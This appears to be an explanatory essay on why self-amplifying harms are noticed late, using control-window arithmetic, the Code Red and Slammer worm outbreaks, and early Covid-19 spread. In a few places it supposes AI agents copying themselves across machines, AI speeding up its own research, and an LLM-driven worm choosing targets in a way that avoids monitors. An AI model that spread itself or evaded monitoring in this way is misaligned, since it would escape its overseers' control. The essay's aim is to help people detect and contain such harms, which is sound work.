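# Exponential growth and the late visibility of AI-driven harm

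## Why a doubling harm looks small until late

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Money at compound interest grows this way, as do an epidemic in its early weeks and a computer worm, which is a program that spreads from machine to machine without anyone's help. These processes are self-amplifying, meaning that their current size adds to their growth. Each infected machine infects others, so twice as many infected machines produce new infections twice as fast. A factory that poisons ten people a week is not self-amplifying, because its past victims don't cause new ones.

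Some harms from artificial intelligence could also grow this way. Software agents might copy themselves onto new machines, and AI systems might speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Such a process is too small to notice for most of its course, then seems to arrive all at once. The size at which people can notice it may be close to the size beyond which they can no longer stop it. The time it takes to grow from one size to the other is mostly a matter of arithmetic.

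### What doubling does

The doubling time, T, is the time in which the process doubles in size while it grows exponentially. If the process starts at size N0, its size after a time t is

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

A harm that doubles at a regular interval is twice as large after one doubling, 1,024 times as large after ten, and a little over a million times as large after twenty.

The usual illustration is a puzzle about a pond. Algae double in area every day and cover the whole pond after 60 days, so when do they cover half of it? The answer is day 59, and *Mathematical modelling of exponential growth as a rich learning environment for mathematics classrooms* lists the puzzle among those whose answers astonish people. On day 53 the algae cover 0.8% of the water, and on day 50 about a thousandth, so the pond would look clean to someone who walked past every morning for the first seven weeks.

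About half of the total growth happens in the last doubling time, T, because the last doubling adds about as much as all the earlier ones together. If one unit doubles n times, the last doubling adds 2^(n−1) units, and the earlier ones add a total of 2^(n−1) − 1. For twenty doublings, those amounts are 524,288 and 524,287 units.

A process that doubles at regular intervals is small, relative to its final size, for most of its growth. Growing from 1 to 1,000,000 takes 19.9 doublings, and the first 13.3 bring it only to 10,000, which is 1% of its final size. The process therefore spends two thirds of its time below 1%. This share rises with the final size, reaching seven ninths for growth from 1 to a billion.

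An exponential process does not change when it seems to "take off". Where the curve appears to bend depends on the scale of the vertical axis. On a chart that runs up to 1,000, the curve seems to turn upward around 100. On a chart that runs up to a million, the same curve looks flat at 100 and seems to turn upward around 100,000. On a logarithmic axis, where each equal step up multiplies the value by the same factor, the curve is a straight line.

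### From noticing to stopping

Five terms describe the race between the process and the people who try to stop it.

The detection level, D, is the size at which the available monitoring first gives a signal. Recognition occurs when someone with authority to act understands what the signal means. It can come long after detection, because an alarm may sit unread or look like an ordinary fault. The control limit, C, is the largest size at which the available response can still stop the process. The response delay, R, is the time from detection until a countermeasure takes effect, including recognition, decision and technical work. The control window, W, is the time the process takes to grow from D to C.

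The control limit depends on the response as much as on the process. Technicians who disconnect infected machines by hand can handle perhaps a few hundred, while an operator who can block the worm's traffic at the core of the network can handle far more. Each possible response has its own C and R.

The window follows from the growth formula. At detection the size is D, and a time t later it is D × 2^(t/T). It reaches C when 2^(t/T) equals C/D, which gives

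W = T × log2(C/D)

where log2(C/D) is the number of doublings between D and C. The countermeasure takes effect at time R, when the size is D × 2^(R/T). Control succeeds only if that size is still below C, in other words only if

R < T × log2(C/D)

If C lies below D, the logarithm is negative and there is no window. The process passes the point of control before it gives any signal, so even an instant response comes too late, and drills and faster decisions are useless. Finer monitoring or a stronger response can still help, as can a safeguard that runs all the time without needing an alarm, such as a cap on how many new connections a machine may open per second.

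Suppose a process doubles every 6 hours, monitoring first detects it at 10,000 units, and the available response can stop it up to 100,000. Growing from 10,000 to 100,000 takes 3.3 doublings, so the window is about 20 hours. A response that takes 24 hours fails, because the process has doubled four times and reached 160,000 units. If better monitoring cuts the detection level to 1,000, the window grows to about 40 hours. The same 24-hour response then succeeds with about 16 hours to spare, because the process has reached only 16,000 units.

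Better detection is only one of the ways out:

| Case | T | D | C | R | Window | Size when the response takes effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 h | 10,000 | 100,000 | 24 h | 19.9 h | 160,000 | fails |
| Tenfold better detector | 6 h | 1,000 | 100,000 | 24 h | 39.9 h | 16,000 | succeeds |
| Faster response | 6 h | 10,000 | 100,000 | 18 h | 19.9 h | 80,000 | succeeds |
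| Stronger response | 6 h | 10,000 | 200,000 | 24 h | 25.9 h | 160,000 | succeeds |
| Slower growth | 8 h | 10,000 | 100,000 | 24 h | 26.6 h | 80,000 | succeeds |

A detector that is ten times more sensitive catches a doubling harm about 3.3 doublings earlier, so the time gained depends on the doubling time. If the harm doubles every month, that gives more than three months. If it doubles every 6 hours, that gives 20 hours, which may be enough to wake people and assemble them. If it doubles every minute, that gives three minutes and twenty seconds, which is too short for any human procedure. Money spent on the same improvement in monitoring therefore has very different value for fast and slow processes.

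In the formula, halving D, doubling C and shortening R by one doubling time each gain the same amount of time. Slowing growth instead lengthens the whole window in proportion, so doubling T doubles W. A crude early measure can therefore be worth taking even if it doesn't stop the process. In the starting case, suppose that 6 hours after detection, when the process has reached 20,000, someone applies a partial measure that lengthens the doubling time from 6 hours to 12. When the full response takes effect 18 hours later, the size is about 57,000, well under the limit.

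A weak response that comes quickly can also beat a strong one that comes late. If a harm doubles every 6 hours, a measure that takes 24 hours and can stop 100,000 units works only if the harm is detected below 6,250 units. A measure that takes 6 hours and can stop only 20,000 units allows detection up to 10,000, so it leaves more room for late detection despite being a fifth as strong. But acting early means relying on weak signals (early evidence that fits a growing harm but also fits harmless explanations). In a well-known case, the United States launched a swine flu campaign in 1976 in response to an early signal that later faded.

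### Why counts mislead

So far D has stood for the true size of the process at the first signal, but people who watch a process rarely know its true size. They know how many units someone has reported and how much harm has become visible. Both figures underestimate the true size, for different reasons.

Suppose first that each unit comes to anyone's attention with a small probability p, independently of the others. The chance that M units produce no report at all is (1 − p)^M, so the chance of at least one report is

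1 − (1 − p)^M

If each unit has a probability p = 0.001 of being reported, it takes about 3,000 units (roughly 3/p) to make at least one report 95% likely. A process that starts from one unit and doubles every 6 hours takes almost three days, or eleven and a half doublings, to reach that number. The first report is also poor evidence that the problem is small. Nine times out of ten, it arrives when there are between about 50 and 3,000 units, so an official who assumes that one report means one unit may underestimate the problem by a factor of 1,000.

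Organisations often wait for several reports before acting, to avoid a false alarm (acting on a signal when no harm is growing). Being 95% sure of at least five reports takes about 9,150 units, roughly three times as many as for a single report. That threefold increase takes only 1.6 doublings. Whether the delay is acceptable depends on the length of the window. In the starting case above, it would use up 10 of the 20 hours.

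The independence assumption makes early detection look more likely than it is. Units often stay hidden for a shared reason, such as sitting on a network that nobody monitors, and then thousands of them may produce no report. Once people know what to look for, the reported count starts to exaggerate growth instead. As long as p stays constant, the count is too low but doubles at the right pace. If p rises from 0.001 to 0.01 as attention grows, the count gains 3.3 doublings that did not happen in the process itself.

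The other source of error is delay. If harm becomes visible only after a lag L, the visible harm reflects the size of the process a time L ago, and since then it has kept on doubling. The true size is

2^(L/T) times what the visible harm implies

If the visible harm lags by two doubling times, the true figure is 4 times what it implies, and if it lags by ten, the true figure is 1,024 times as large. The lag also shortens the window by its full length. With a 12-hour lag in the starting case, the true figure is 40,000 units when the visible harm implies 10,000, and the 20-hour window has shrunk to 8 hours.

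The delay between harm occurring and becoming visible also hides the success of a countermeasure. Call this delay L, and the time harm takes to double T. If a countermeasure stops all growth today, visible harm will keep rising for another L, reaching 2^(L/T) times its current level. People who judge the countermeasure by visible harm will conclude for a while that it does not work, and may drop it or add further measures.

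The corrections for underreporting and lag multiply. With a reporting probability of 1% and a lag of two doubling times, ten reports suggest about 4,000 units (10 × 100 × 4). The accuracy of this estimate depends on the reporting probability and the lag, and early on both are usually guesses.

### How people misjudge growth

Even with good counts, people still have to extrapolate from them, and fifty years of experiments suggest that most people do this badly. Wagenaar and Sagaria reported an early and influential experiment in *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975). Their subjects saw a few yearly values of an index that grew by a constant factor and estimated by intuition its value some years later. If the values are 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, the correct answer five years later is 22,026. Ninety percent of the subjects gave less than half the correct value.

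Timmers and Wagenaar restate the result as a simple model in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*. If the true growth factor per step is e^b, people extrapolate as if it were α × e^(βb). The multiplier α varied between people but was usually 1 or slightly more. β is the share of the exponent people take into account, and for most subjects it was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and about 0.04 when they saw graphs. Under this model, with α at 1 and β at 0.20, people shown the series above would forecast about 400.

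Someone who uses a fifth of the real exponent will think the doubling time, and therefore the control window, is five times its real length. In the starting case above, a manager with that bias would estimate a doubling time of 30 hours and a window of 100 hours, and would consider a 24-hour response prompt. The laboratory figure may not apply to people who do the calculation on paper, because the subjects had to rely on intuition.

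More data does not seem to correct the error. In a follow-up, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) attribute it to people assuming a constant growth factor that is too low. To test whether growth is easier to judge when people can picture it, they ran three experiments in 1979 on the spread of duckweed, a small floating plant, across a pond. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, cite that work as evidence that the bias persists in this setting too.

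One change in presentation, showing a falling series instead of a rising one, helped a good deal. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 Utrecht students 21 problems with series that fell by a constant factor, allowing half a minute for each. The best quarter of those who predicted a future value came close to the correct one, and the median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65. Timmers and Wagenaar suggest that because a falling series shows its big changes first and has little room left before zero, readers can already find the right range from the numbers on the page. Many growing quantities have a falling counterpart. Timmers and Wagenaar propose reporting the average time between two crimes instead of the number of crimes, and a monitoring team could likewise report the average time between two new infections.

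Cautious forecasts in the 1975 design may reflect good sense, since five data points do not prove that growth will continue at the same rate, and real-world growth eventually slows. This objection is much weaker against experiments that state the growth rate, as *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) did for an infectious disease. The correct answers correspond to 974 cases growing for 30 days. Of the participants who were told that cases grow by 26% a day, 90% underestimated the total, and their median answer was 15,000 when the true value was 999,253. Participants who received almost the same information as a doubling time of 3 days did better, but 67% still underestimated, and their median was 256,000 against a true value of 997,376.

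Schonger and Sele also asked how many cases would be prevented by slowing daily growth from 26% to 9%. The correct answer was 986,330, and the median answer was 8,600, more than a hundred times too low. This is probably the most troublesome number in the literature for anyone who has to argue for an early countermeasure, because people who misjudge growth make an even larger error about the benefit of slowing it.

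Knowing about the bias does little to prevent it. In an earlier experiment, reported in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), the same researchers asked participants what they thought others would answer. Depending on the wording, 83% or 91% expected others to guess too low, but the participants still guessed too low themselves.

People also misjudge exponential growth when they see it on a chart. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) had 521 people continue trends in scatterplots. Participants continued straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential trends when the data were noisy, as early data on a real harm nearly always are. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, an experiment with 122 participants during the Covid-19 pandemic, found that the underestimates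 were largest on ordinary linear axes and for a more advanced epidemic.

Lammers and colleagues tested whether correcting the error changes what people want done. They ran three online studies in the United States in the second half of March 2020, when recorded coronavirus cases were doubling about every three days. Each study had more than 500 participants, according to a press release that Therapy Toronto reposted. In the first study, people estimated the total number of cases for each of the past five days. The objection about future slowing does not apply here, because those days were already over. On average, people underestimated the growth by 45.7%. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, which is what happens when someone draws a straight line across a rising curve. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did.

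In the next study, half of the participants first read a short warning that many people forget how the pace of spread increases, and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates followed the real curve more closely, and they supported social distancing more than the other half did (P = 0.019). In the last study, participants estimated the number of cases 15 days ahead. Everyone learned the current number and the three-day doubling time, but one group estimated the final figure directly, while the other first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart. The step-by-step group's final estimates were 173% higher, and that group was more favourable to distancing and a lockdown (P = 0.024).

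Since both groups in the last study knew the doubling time, the gain came from walking through the doublings one by one, which would be easy to do in a crisis meeting. The studies show less about support. The text gives significance levels but not the size of the shift, and participants stated an opinion without having to give anything up, as they would in a real decision to shut something down. Lammers and colleagues also note that earlier attempts to correct the bias had mostly failed. They suspect that theirs worked because the threat was personal and constantly in the news. A self-amplifying harm that nobody has heard of yet would be neither personal nor in the news.

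### Saturation, and other things that look sudden

No process doubles forever. Saturation is the slowing of growth as the process runs out of hosts, machines or other resources, and Schonger and Sele note that a model with such a limit may suit the long run better. The standard one is the logistic equation,

dN/dt = r × N × (1 − N/K)

where K is the largest size that the surroundings can support and r equals ln 2 / T. While N is tiny compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential. At a tenth of K the growth rate has fallen by a tenth, at half of K by half, and near K growth stops.

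In a class exercise by Bird Conservation Research, pupils start with five duckweed plants in a beaker of pond water and count the leaves every second day. The handout describes a slow early lag phase, a rapid phase and a steady state. The word "lag" fits the number of new leaves per day but not the growth rate per leaf, which in the logistic equation is highest at the very beginning, when there are the fewest leaves.

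Saturation usually comes too late to affect the control window. If the process in the starting case could reach at most 1,000,000 machines, the slowdown would lengthen the window between 10,000 and 100,000 by less than an hour. But saturation greatly affects forecasts of the final size. When pure doubling would give 1,000,000, the logistic process stands at 500,000, and the gap between the two curves then widens. Early data hardly help to distinguish the curves, because they nearly coincide at 1% of the maximum. A forecaster who extrapolates the doubling too far will predict more victims than exist, which makes the next warning less credible. Saturation is still no substitute for control, because a process that stops when it runs out of machines to infect has already done its harm.

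Some self-amplifying processes depart from steady doubling in other ways. The doubling time might shrink, for example if AI systems speed up AI research, which would make the window shorter than the formula gives. A process that needs a minimum population to keep going, as self-copying AI agents might, may not double at all at first and can die out.

A harm can also look sudden without amplifying itself. A faulty software update that reaches 50,000 machines in one night is a step change: the count jumps and then stays where it is. There was no early phase in which anyone could have caught it, and a day's delay afterwards adds a day's damage on those machines but no new machines. Steady growth that people notice late is also common. If a fault spreads to 2,500 more machines every 6 hours and sets off an alarm at 10,000, it feels exactly like the starting case to the people on duty. But 24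 hours later the count is 20,000, compared with 160,000 in the starting case, and it reaches 100,000 only nine days after the alarm. A 24-hour response is ample there, and an emergency shutdown might do more harm than it prevents.

Counts taken at equal intervals show a constant ratio if the process doubles, a constant difference if it grows steadily, and one jump between two flat stretches if it was a step. Any two counts fit all three patterns, so it takes at least three to begin telling them apart. The comparison also requires that the probability of a case being reported stayed the same throughout, which it seldom does in the first days of an alarm.

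## Two computer worms, Code Red and Slammer

Code Red in July 2001 and Slammer in January 2003 each infected most of the machines they could reach before anyone stopped them. Both spread by random scanning, in which an infected machine generates internet addresses at random and sends a probe to each one. Most probes reach nothing, or a machine that the worm can't infect, but occasionally one reaches a vulnerable machine, which then starts scanning too. Researchers could measure this growth unusually well because blocks of unused addresses, which nobody has a reason to contact, receive a proportional share of the probes.

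### How a scanning worm grows

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues apply the logistic equation to a scanning worm, with i as the share of vulnerable machines that are infected:

di/dt = β × i × (1 − i)

The contact rate β is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine finds per unit of time. The factor 1 − i is the chance that a machine it finds is not infected already. The solution is

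i(t) = e^(β(t − h)) / (1 + e^(β(t − h)))

where h is the time at which half of the vulnerable machines are infected. For a worm that scans at random,

β = r × N / 2^32

where r is the number of probes each infected machine sends per second, N is the number of vulnerable machines, and 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) is the number of possible addresses in IPv4, the addressing system both worms scanned.

Early on, the number of infected machines doubles every ln 2 / β. Growth slows as more of the worm's probes land on machines it has already infected. The speed of the spread depends only on the product of r and N, so a worm that scans ten times faster can spread just as quickly through a tenth as many machines.

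The equation gives an average, but chance in the first few infections can make a real outbreak much faster or slower. Moore and colleagues simulated 100 outbreaks of a worm like Code Red. After four hours, the average outbreak had infected 55% of vulnerable machines, and 95 of the 100 had infected no more than 80%. They judged defences by the higher figure because a defence built for the average outbreak would fail regularly.

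### Code Red

The security company eEye published the flaw behind Code Red on 18 June 2001, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. A first version of the worm appeared on 12 July. It spread slowly because its random number generator started from the same value on every machine, so all copies went through the same list of addresses and kept probing machines that were already infected or immune. At about 10:00 UTC on 19 July, a variant appeared that gave each machine its own list but was otherwise the same program. By midnight it had infected more than 359,000 machines. People could have measured the first version carefully for a week and learned almost nothing about how fast the second would grow.

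In *Code-Red* (2002), Moore, Shannon and Brown reconstructed the outbreak mainly from probes that reached a research network covering 1/256 of all addresses. An infected machine sent about 11 probes a second and so reached this network about every 23 seconds on average, which meant the count of infected machines lagged only slightly behind the true number. They compared the data with a logistic curve that has a growth rate of β = 1.6 per hour and reaches half of 360,000 machines at 16:00 UTC. On that curve, the worm had infected about 120 machines by 11:00, 1% of the total shortly after 13:00, 10% by about 14:40, and 90% less than three hours after that. The measured rate of infection peaked at about 2,000 new machines a minute.

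Moore and colleagues noticed a sudden influx of probes on the morning of 19 July, though they don't give the hour. At 16:30 UTC (9:30 a.m. in San Diego), a filter on a campus router began blocking traffic to their network to relieve congestion. By then the curve had reached 69%. The filter also cut off their packet recorder, so they filled the gap with sampled data.

The worm's own code, rather than any human response, ended the spread that day. The worm checked the date on each machine's clock, and at midnight UTC it switched from infecting machines to attacking the White House website. Growth was already slowing because few vulnerable machines were left, but the worm would have infected more without the switch.

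Because of the same date check, everyone knew the worm would start again on 1 August. News coverage was heavy, and the patch was free. Every day from 24 July, Moore and colleagues probed 10,000 of the computers infected in July to see whether they had been patched. The patched share rose by an average of 1.5% a day until the end of the month. On 1 August the worm returned and reached about 275,000 addresses by midnight. The patched share rose from 32% to 64% only after the worm returned. Late detection can't explain this second outbreak, because people had detected the worm almost two weeks earlier.

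Counting infected machines also became harder in August. Between 2 and 16 August, two million different addresses sent out the worm, but no more than 143,000 were active in any ten-minute period. Internet providers often give a machine a new address when it reconnects, so one infected machine could be counted many times, and a cumulative total would have made the outbreak look far larger than it was.

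### Slammer

Slammer began to spread just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003, through a flaw that Microsoft had patched months earlier. It sent probes as fast as the infected machine's connection allowed, whereas Code Red had to wait for a reply or a timeout before moving on from an address. Early in the outbreak, a machine infected with Slammer averaged about 4,000 probes a second, several hundred times Code Red's rate.

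In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimate that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It reached its full scanning rate, over 55 million probes a second across the internet, in about three minutes. Growth then fell below the logistic curve because the probes had filled the available network capacity. The researchers counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and believe the true number was larger.

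Slammer carried no destructive code, but its traffic alone did a lot of damage. In *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), Moore, Paxson and colleagues list cancelled flights, failures in Bank of America's cash machines and trouble with the data terminals of an emergency call centre near Seattle. Many sites began filtering the worm's traffic within an hour, even though it was a Saturday. The filters relieved the congestion but prevented few infections, because Slammer had infected almost every vulnerable machine long before the first filters were in place.

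People noticed Slammer quickly because it clogged their networks. Moore and colleagues think that if it had scanned for ten minutes and then stopped, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days. More than 75,000 infected machines would then have been available for later use.

The papers on Slammer give doubling times of 37 minutes for Code Red and 8.5 seconds for Slammer. Both figures seem to be the time in which the worm grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) instead of 2, which is 1/β for a growth rate β. Code Red's rate of 1.6 per hour gives a 1/β of 37.5 minutes and a doubling time of 26 minutes. Slammer's estimated rate of 7 per minute gives a 1/β of 8.6 seconds and a doubling time of 6 seconds. Slammer's rate is uncertain, since 75,000 machines each sending 4,000 probes a second would give a doubling time of 10 seconds. On any of these figures, Code Red's doubling time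 is more than 150 times as long as Slammer's.

| | Code Red, 19 July 2001 | Slammer, 25 January 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines infected | about 359,000 | at least 75,000 |
| Doubling time as published | 37 min | 8.5 s |
| Doubling time from β | 26 min | 6 s |
| Time to infect most vulnerable machines | under 14 h | under 10 min |
| When operators noticed | that morning (San Diego time), hour not recorded | within the hour, exact time not recorded |
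| What ended the spread | the worm's own date check, with growth already slowing | a shortage of uninfected machines |
| Doublings in a 30-minute response, as published | 0.8 | 212 |
| Doublings in a 30-minute response, from β | 1.2 | about 300 |
| Control window from 1% to 10% infected, from β | 86 min | 20 s |

The number of doublings given for Slammer is hypothetical, since about 16 are enough to go from one machine to 75,000. Suppose that operators get a warning when 1% of machines are infected and need 30 minutes to put a filter in place. In that time, Code Red would grow from 3,600 machines to about 8,000. Slammer would pass 90% after one minute, according to the growth equation. Congestion stretched this to several minutes, but a filter put in place after half an hour would still have been too late to stop the spread.

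The last row uses the control-window formula, with 1% as the detection level and 10% as the control limit. Those percentages are only illustrative, but any other pair would give the same ratio between the two worms' windows. Well-prepared people can do a lot in 86 minutes, so a faster human response could have helped against Code Red. Slammer's 20 seconds were too short for someone to read the alert and decide whether to believe it, so only defences already in place could have limited it.

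### How fast and how widely a filter must act

The *Internet Quarantine* simulations estimated what a response to Code Red would have required. Moore and colleagues modelled 360,000 vulnerable machines and 10 probes a second, and compared two ways of blocking the worm. Address blacklisting blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected. Content filtering blocks any traffic that matches the worm's signature. In the first set of simulations, every machine on the internet took part in the blocking. The reaction time covered detection, spreading the news and switching on the block.

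Blacklisting kept infections below 1% over 24 hours only if the reaction time was under 20 minutes, while content filtering could take two hours. A content filter needs only one signature, so the delay occurs once, but a blacklist needs a new entry for every infected machine, so the delay starts again with each infection. With these settings, an infected machine takes 20 minutes on average to find its next victim. If machines are blocked sooner than that, each infection causes fewer than one new infection on average and the outbreak dies out, but with a longer delay the worm keeps spreading even as the blacklist grows.

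These limits are somewhat strict for the real Code Red, because the equation gives a doubling time of 14 minutes for ten probes a second and 360,000 machines, about half the measured time. The limits shrink in proportion to a worm's scanning rate. At 100 probes a second, holding infections to 10% required a reaction within 3 minutes with blacklisting or 18 minutes with content filtering. At 1,000 probes a second, content filtering had to act within 2 minutes. Slammer is close to this last case, because it scanned faster but had fewer machines to find.

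Universal participation is unrealistic, so Moore and colleagues also modelled partial filtering on the internet as it was in July 2001, when it consisted of 11,582 separately run networks. In their model, content filtering began two hours after a Code Red-like worm started spreading. When three quarters of the networks filtered traffic to and from their own customers, the worm still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. When only the 40 best-connected providers filtered all the traffic passing through them, it reached less than 5%, because those providers carried about 98% of the paths between vulnerable machines.

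Even filtering by the top 100 providers could not hold infections below 18% against a faster worm that sent 100 probes a second, no matter how quickly the filtering started. These providers covered about 99% of paths. If the gaps were spread evenly, a worm limited to the remaining 1% would double about every two hours instead of in under a minute and a half, which still allows almost twelve doublings in a day. In this case, coverage limits how well filtering can contain the worm.

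The simulations suggest that people could have contained Code Red if they had responded within about two hours and dozens of competing companies had acted together. Moore and colleagues conclude from the experience of July 2001 that administrators could not routinely intervene in less than 24 hours.

### Detecting a steady growth rate

Earlier warning could provide some of the missing time. *Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms* (Zou, Gao and colleagues, 2003) proposes looking for a steady growth rate in probes to unused addresses instead of a high count. An alarm based on the count goes off when it passes a threshold. A low threshold produces constant false alarms, because unused addresses receive stray and hostile traffic every day, while a high one uses up the time available to respond.

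When probe traffic exceeds twice its normal level in three successive readings, their system starts a Kalman filter, which updates an estimate of the growth rate with each new noisy measurement. If a worm is spreading, the estimate settles around a constant positive value, even while the number of infections is small, and the system sounds the alarm. A burst of noise makes the estimate hover around zero or wander.

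Zou and colleagues tested the method on simulated outbreaks, with monitors covering about a million addresses. In one Code Red run, the traffic passed the threshold after 128 minutes, with roughly 0.1% of vulnerable machines infected. The growth estimate became steady when the worm had infected between 1% (at 199 minutes) and 2% (at 223 minutes), so confirming the signal took three or four doublings. In *The Monitoring and Early Detection of Internet Worms* (2005), Zou, Gong and colleagues switched to a growth model that uses the logarithm of the traffic, which makes the estimate less noisy. In what appears to be the same run, the new version gave its warning at 157 minutes, with 0.3% infected, so the better statistics alone brought the warning forward by at least 40 minutes.

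In a simulation of Slammer that left out congestion, the 2003 version took a reading every second and detected the worm after 45 seconds, when about 1% of vulnerable machines were infected. The worm infected most of them within three minutes. The warning would leave enough time for a program to switch on filters, but far too little for a person to respond. Someone also has to choose the interval between readings before knowing how fast the next worm will spread. Zou and colleagues suggest running several estimators side by side, each with a different interval.

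These results probably overstate how well the method works. The simulated worms followed the growth pattern built into the filter, and Zou and colleagues took the background noise from measurements on one network, scaling them up for Code Red and reusing them for Slammer. Detection also depends on where the monitors are placed. In the 2005 simulations of a worm that scanned addresses in sequence, monitors in 16 large blocks detected fewer than 0.1% of the infected machines, while monitors covering the same number of addresses in 1,024 smaller blocks detected up to 4%. A worm that already has its victims' addresses, or that picks victims deliberately as one carrying a language model might, would not need to contact unused addresses.

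### Whether automatic blocking does more harm

An automatic defence may be the only kind fast enough to stop a worm, but it will sometimes act on a mistake. If a blacklist wrongly includes a healthy machine, it cuts that machine off from everyone who uses the list. Blocking a whole category of traffic can be worse. Slammer used a channel that little else depended on, so the filters blocked almost no legitimate traffic. Code Red used the same channel as ordinary web traffic, so an automatic block would have taken websites offline. Moore and colleagues accept that filtering a common service could cause more disruption than the worm itself.

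This is a good argument against letting a program shut off web traffic on a weak signal, but other automatic defences are much less disruptive. Content filtering drops only the traffic that matches the worm, so visitors can still reach a web server. However, someone has to produce an accurate signature first, and a worm that keeps changing its form would defeat the filter. Some devices divide a company's network into cells and block a worm's traffic between them. A mistake there cuts links only inside that company.

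A limit on new connections needs no alarm and would do little harm. Most ordinary programs rarely contact many new machines in quick succession, so the limit would barely affect them, but it would slow a scanning worm, which does so constantly. *Internet Quarantine* credits this idea to Matthew Williamson of Hewlett-Packard and says it could slow a worm up to tenfold if every machine had the limit. Growth would remain exponential, but a tenfold slowdown would extend Code Red's window in the table from 86 minutes to 14 hours, longer than an ordinary working day. Slammer's would grow from 20 seconds to a little over three minutes, which is still too short for people to respond but long enough for an automatic filter to test for a worm before blocking anything.

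## Covid-19 in early 2020, when case counts trailed the spread

Researchers could follow Code Red closely because they were monitoring addresses that infected computers kept probing. Nobody had a comparable instrument for SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19. In early 2020, American and British health officials counted only people who fell ill, qualified for a test and tested positive. Each step took time and missed some infections.

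### Undetected spread in Washington State

The first confirmed case in the United States was a traveller from Wuhan who went to a clinic in Snohomish County, near Seattle, on 19 January 2020. Until 27 February, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors to prioritise testing people who had come from an affected area or been in contact with a known case. The country reported 59 more cases in those weeks, all outside Washington State. On 28 February, officials in Snohomish County identified a case in someone who had not travelled.

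Bedford, Greninger and colleagues (2020), in *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington state*, used virus genomes to estimate when the undetected spread began. The virus picks up about two mutations a month, so the differences among genomes give a rough date for their common ancestor. Of 455 genomes from Washington State, 384 belonged to one cluster, which probably came from a single introduction. The cluster's common ancestor dated from about 2 February (95% range 22 January to 10 February), and its doubling time was 3.4 days (2.6 to 4.6). The virus had been spreading around Seattle for three to six weeks before anyone noticed.

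With a 3.4-day doubling time, the cluster would have grown about 200-fold between 2 and 28 February. It would have grown about 1,900-fold from the earliest plausible starting date and about 40-fold from the latest.

Bedford and colleagues made a second estimate by testing 10,382 stored specimens that the Seattle Flu Study had gathered from people with respiratory illness. All 5,270 specimens from before 21 February were negative, and the first positive one dates from that day. By 1 March about 1.1% of specimens were positive. Since 4.5% of the population had a flu-like illness at the time, the team estimated that 0.05% of people had the virus, which would be 1,000 people in an urban area of two million. The estimate is rough because it leaves out infected people without symptoms and the specimens were not a random sample.

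The negative specimens also suggest that testing people regardless of travel, on the scale of the flu study, might have found the virus on 21 February instead of 28 February. That week covered about two of the seven or eight doublings that had gone unseen.

Finding a chain of infections early made a difference. According to a summary printed with the paper, a companion study by Worobey and colleagues found that vigorous public health work had eliminated early introductions of the virus into Germany and the American west coast. In Seattle, scientists sequenced the first community case on 29 February and shared the result immediately, and the authorities quickly introduced social distancing. Even so, Washington State had reported 2,580 cases and 132 deaths by 25 March.

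### What deaths implied about infections

Deaths are harder to overlook than mild infections, but they come later. Suppose people who die of the disease die 21 days after infection, and infections double every 3 days. Infections then double seven times in those 21 days, so the true number is 2^7 = 128 times what the deaths imply.

In evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Sir Chris Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer, recalled that the country had reported 590 cases and 10 deaths by about 12 March. If one infection in a hundred is fatal, 10 deaths imply 1,000 infections three weeks earlier. The number of people infected by 12 March then depends heavily on the doubling time:

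| Doubling time | Growth during a 21-day lag | Infections implied by 10 deaths | Time for 100 intensive-care patients to become 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 128-fold | 128,000 | 9 days |
| 4 days | 38-fold | 38,000 | 12 days |
| 5.5 days | 14-fold | 14,000 | 16.5 days |
| 7 days | 8-fold | 8,000 | 21 days |

Someone who thinks the doubling time is longer than it is will underestimate how many people already have the virus and overestimate how long it will take to spread further.

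The figure of 128 is too high for a real epidemic, because the time from infection to death varies. If half of the people who die do so after 14 days and half after 28, the average is still 21 days but the multiplier falls to 49. During fast growth, most of today's deaths are among people infected 14 days ago, because many more people were infected then than 28 days ago. Even with a multiplier of 49, anyone who took the death count at face value would have been badly misled.

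Confirmed cases had a shorter lag. From 13 March, people in Britain with symptoms had to isolate at home, and health services tested them only if they later needed hospital care. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021) estimated that symptoms appeared about five days after infection and that British patients entered hospital about five days after that. Across the places it studied, except Singapore, the two delays added up to at least 9 days, or three doublings at the measured speed.

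The same delay hid the effect of countermeasures. After Britain advised self-isolation on 13 March, daily confirmed cases kept growing at the old rate for about 9 days and rose eightfold. Italy's cases followed a similar pattern after schools closed on 5 March. Governments that waited to see whether a mild measure had worked before trying a stronger one could expect daily cases to rise eightfold in the meantime.

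### The doubling time that British advisers used

Until 20 March 2020, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advised the British government, used a doubling time of 5 to 6 days and thought the country was two to four weeks behind Italy. Pellis and colleagues later estimated that the doubling time in European countries before strong restrictions averaged just under 3 days, with a range of 2.2 to 4.3.

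The longer figure came from early studies of Wuhan, which estimated 6 to 7 days from small and incomplete data. Those studies appeared in leading journals, and later studies kept citing them. Estimates of faster growth, including one in January from Chinese data, were mostly in papers that had not been peer reviewed.

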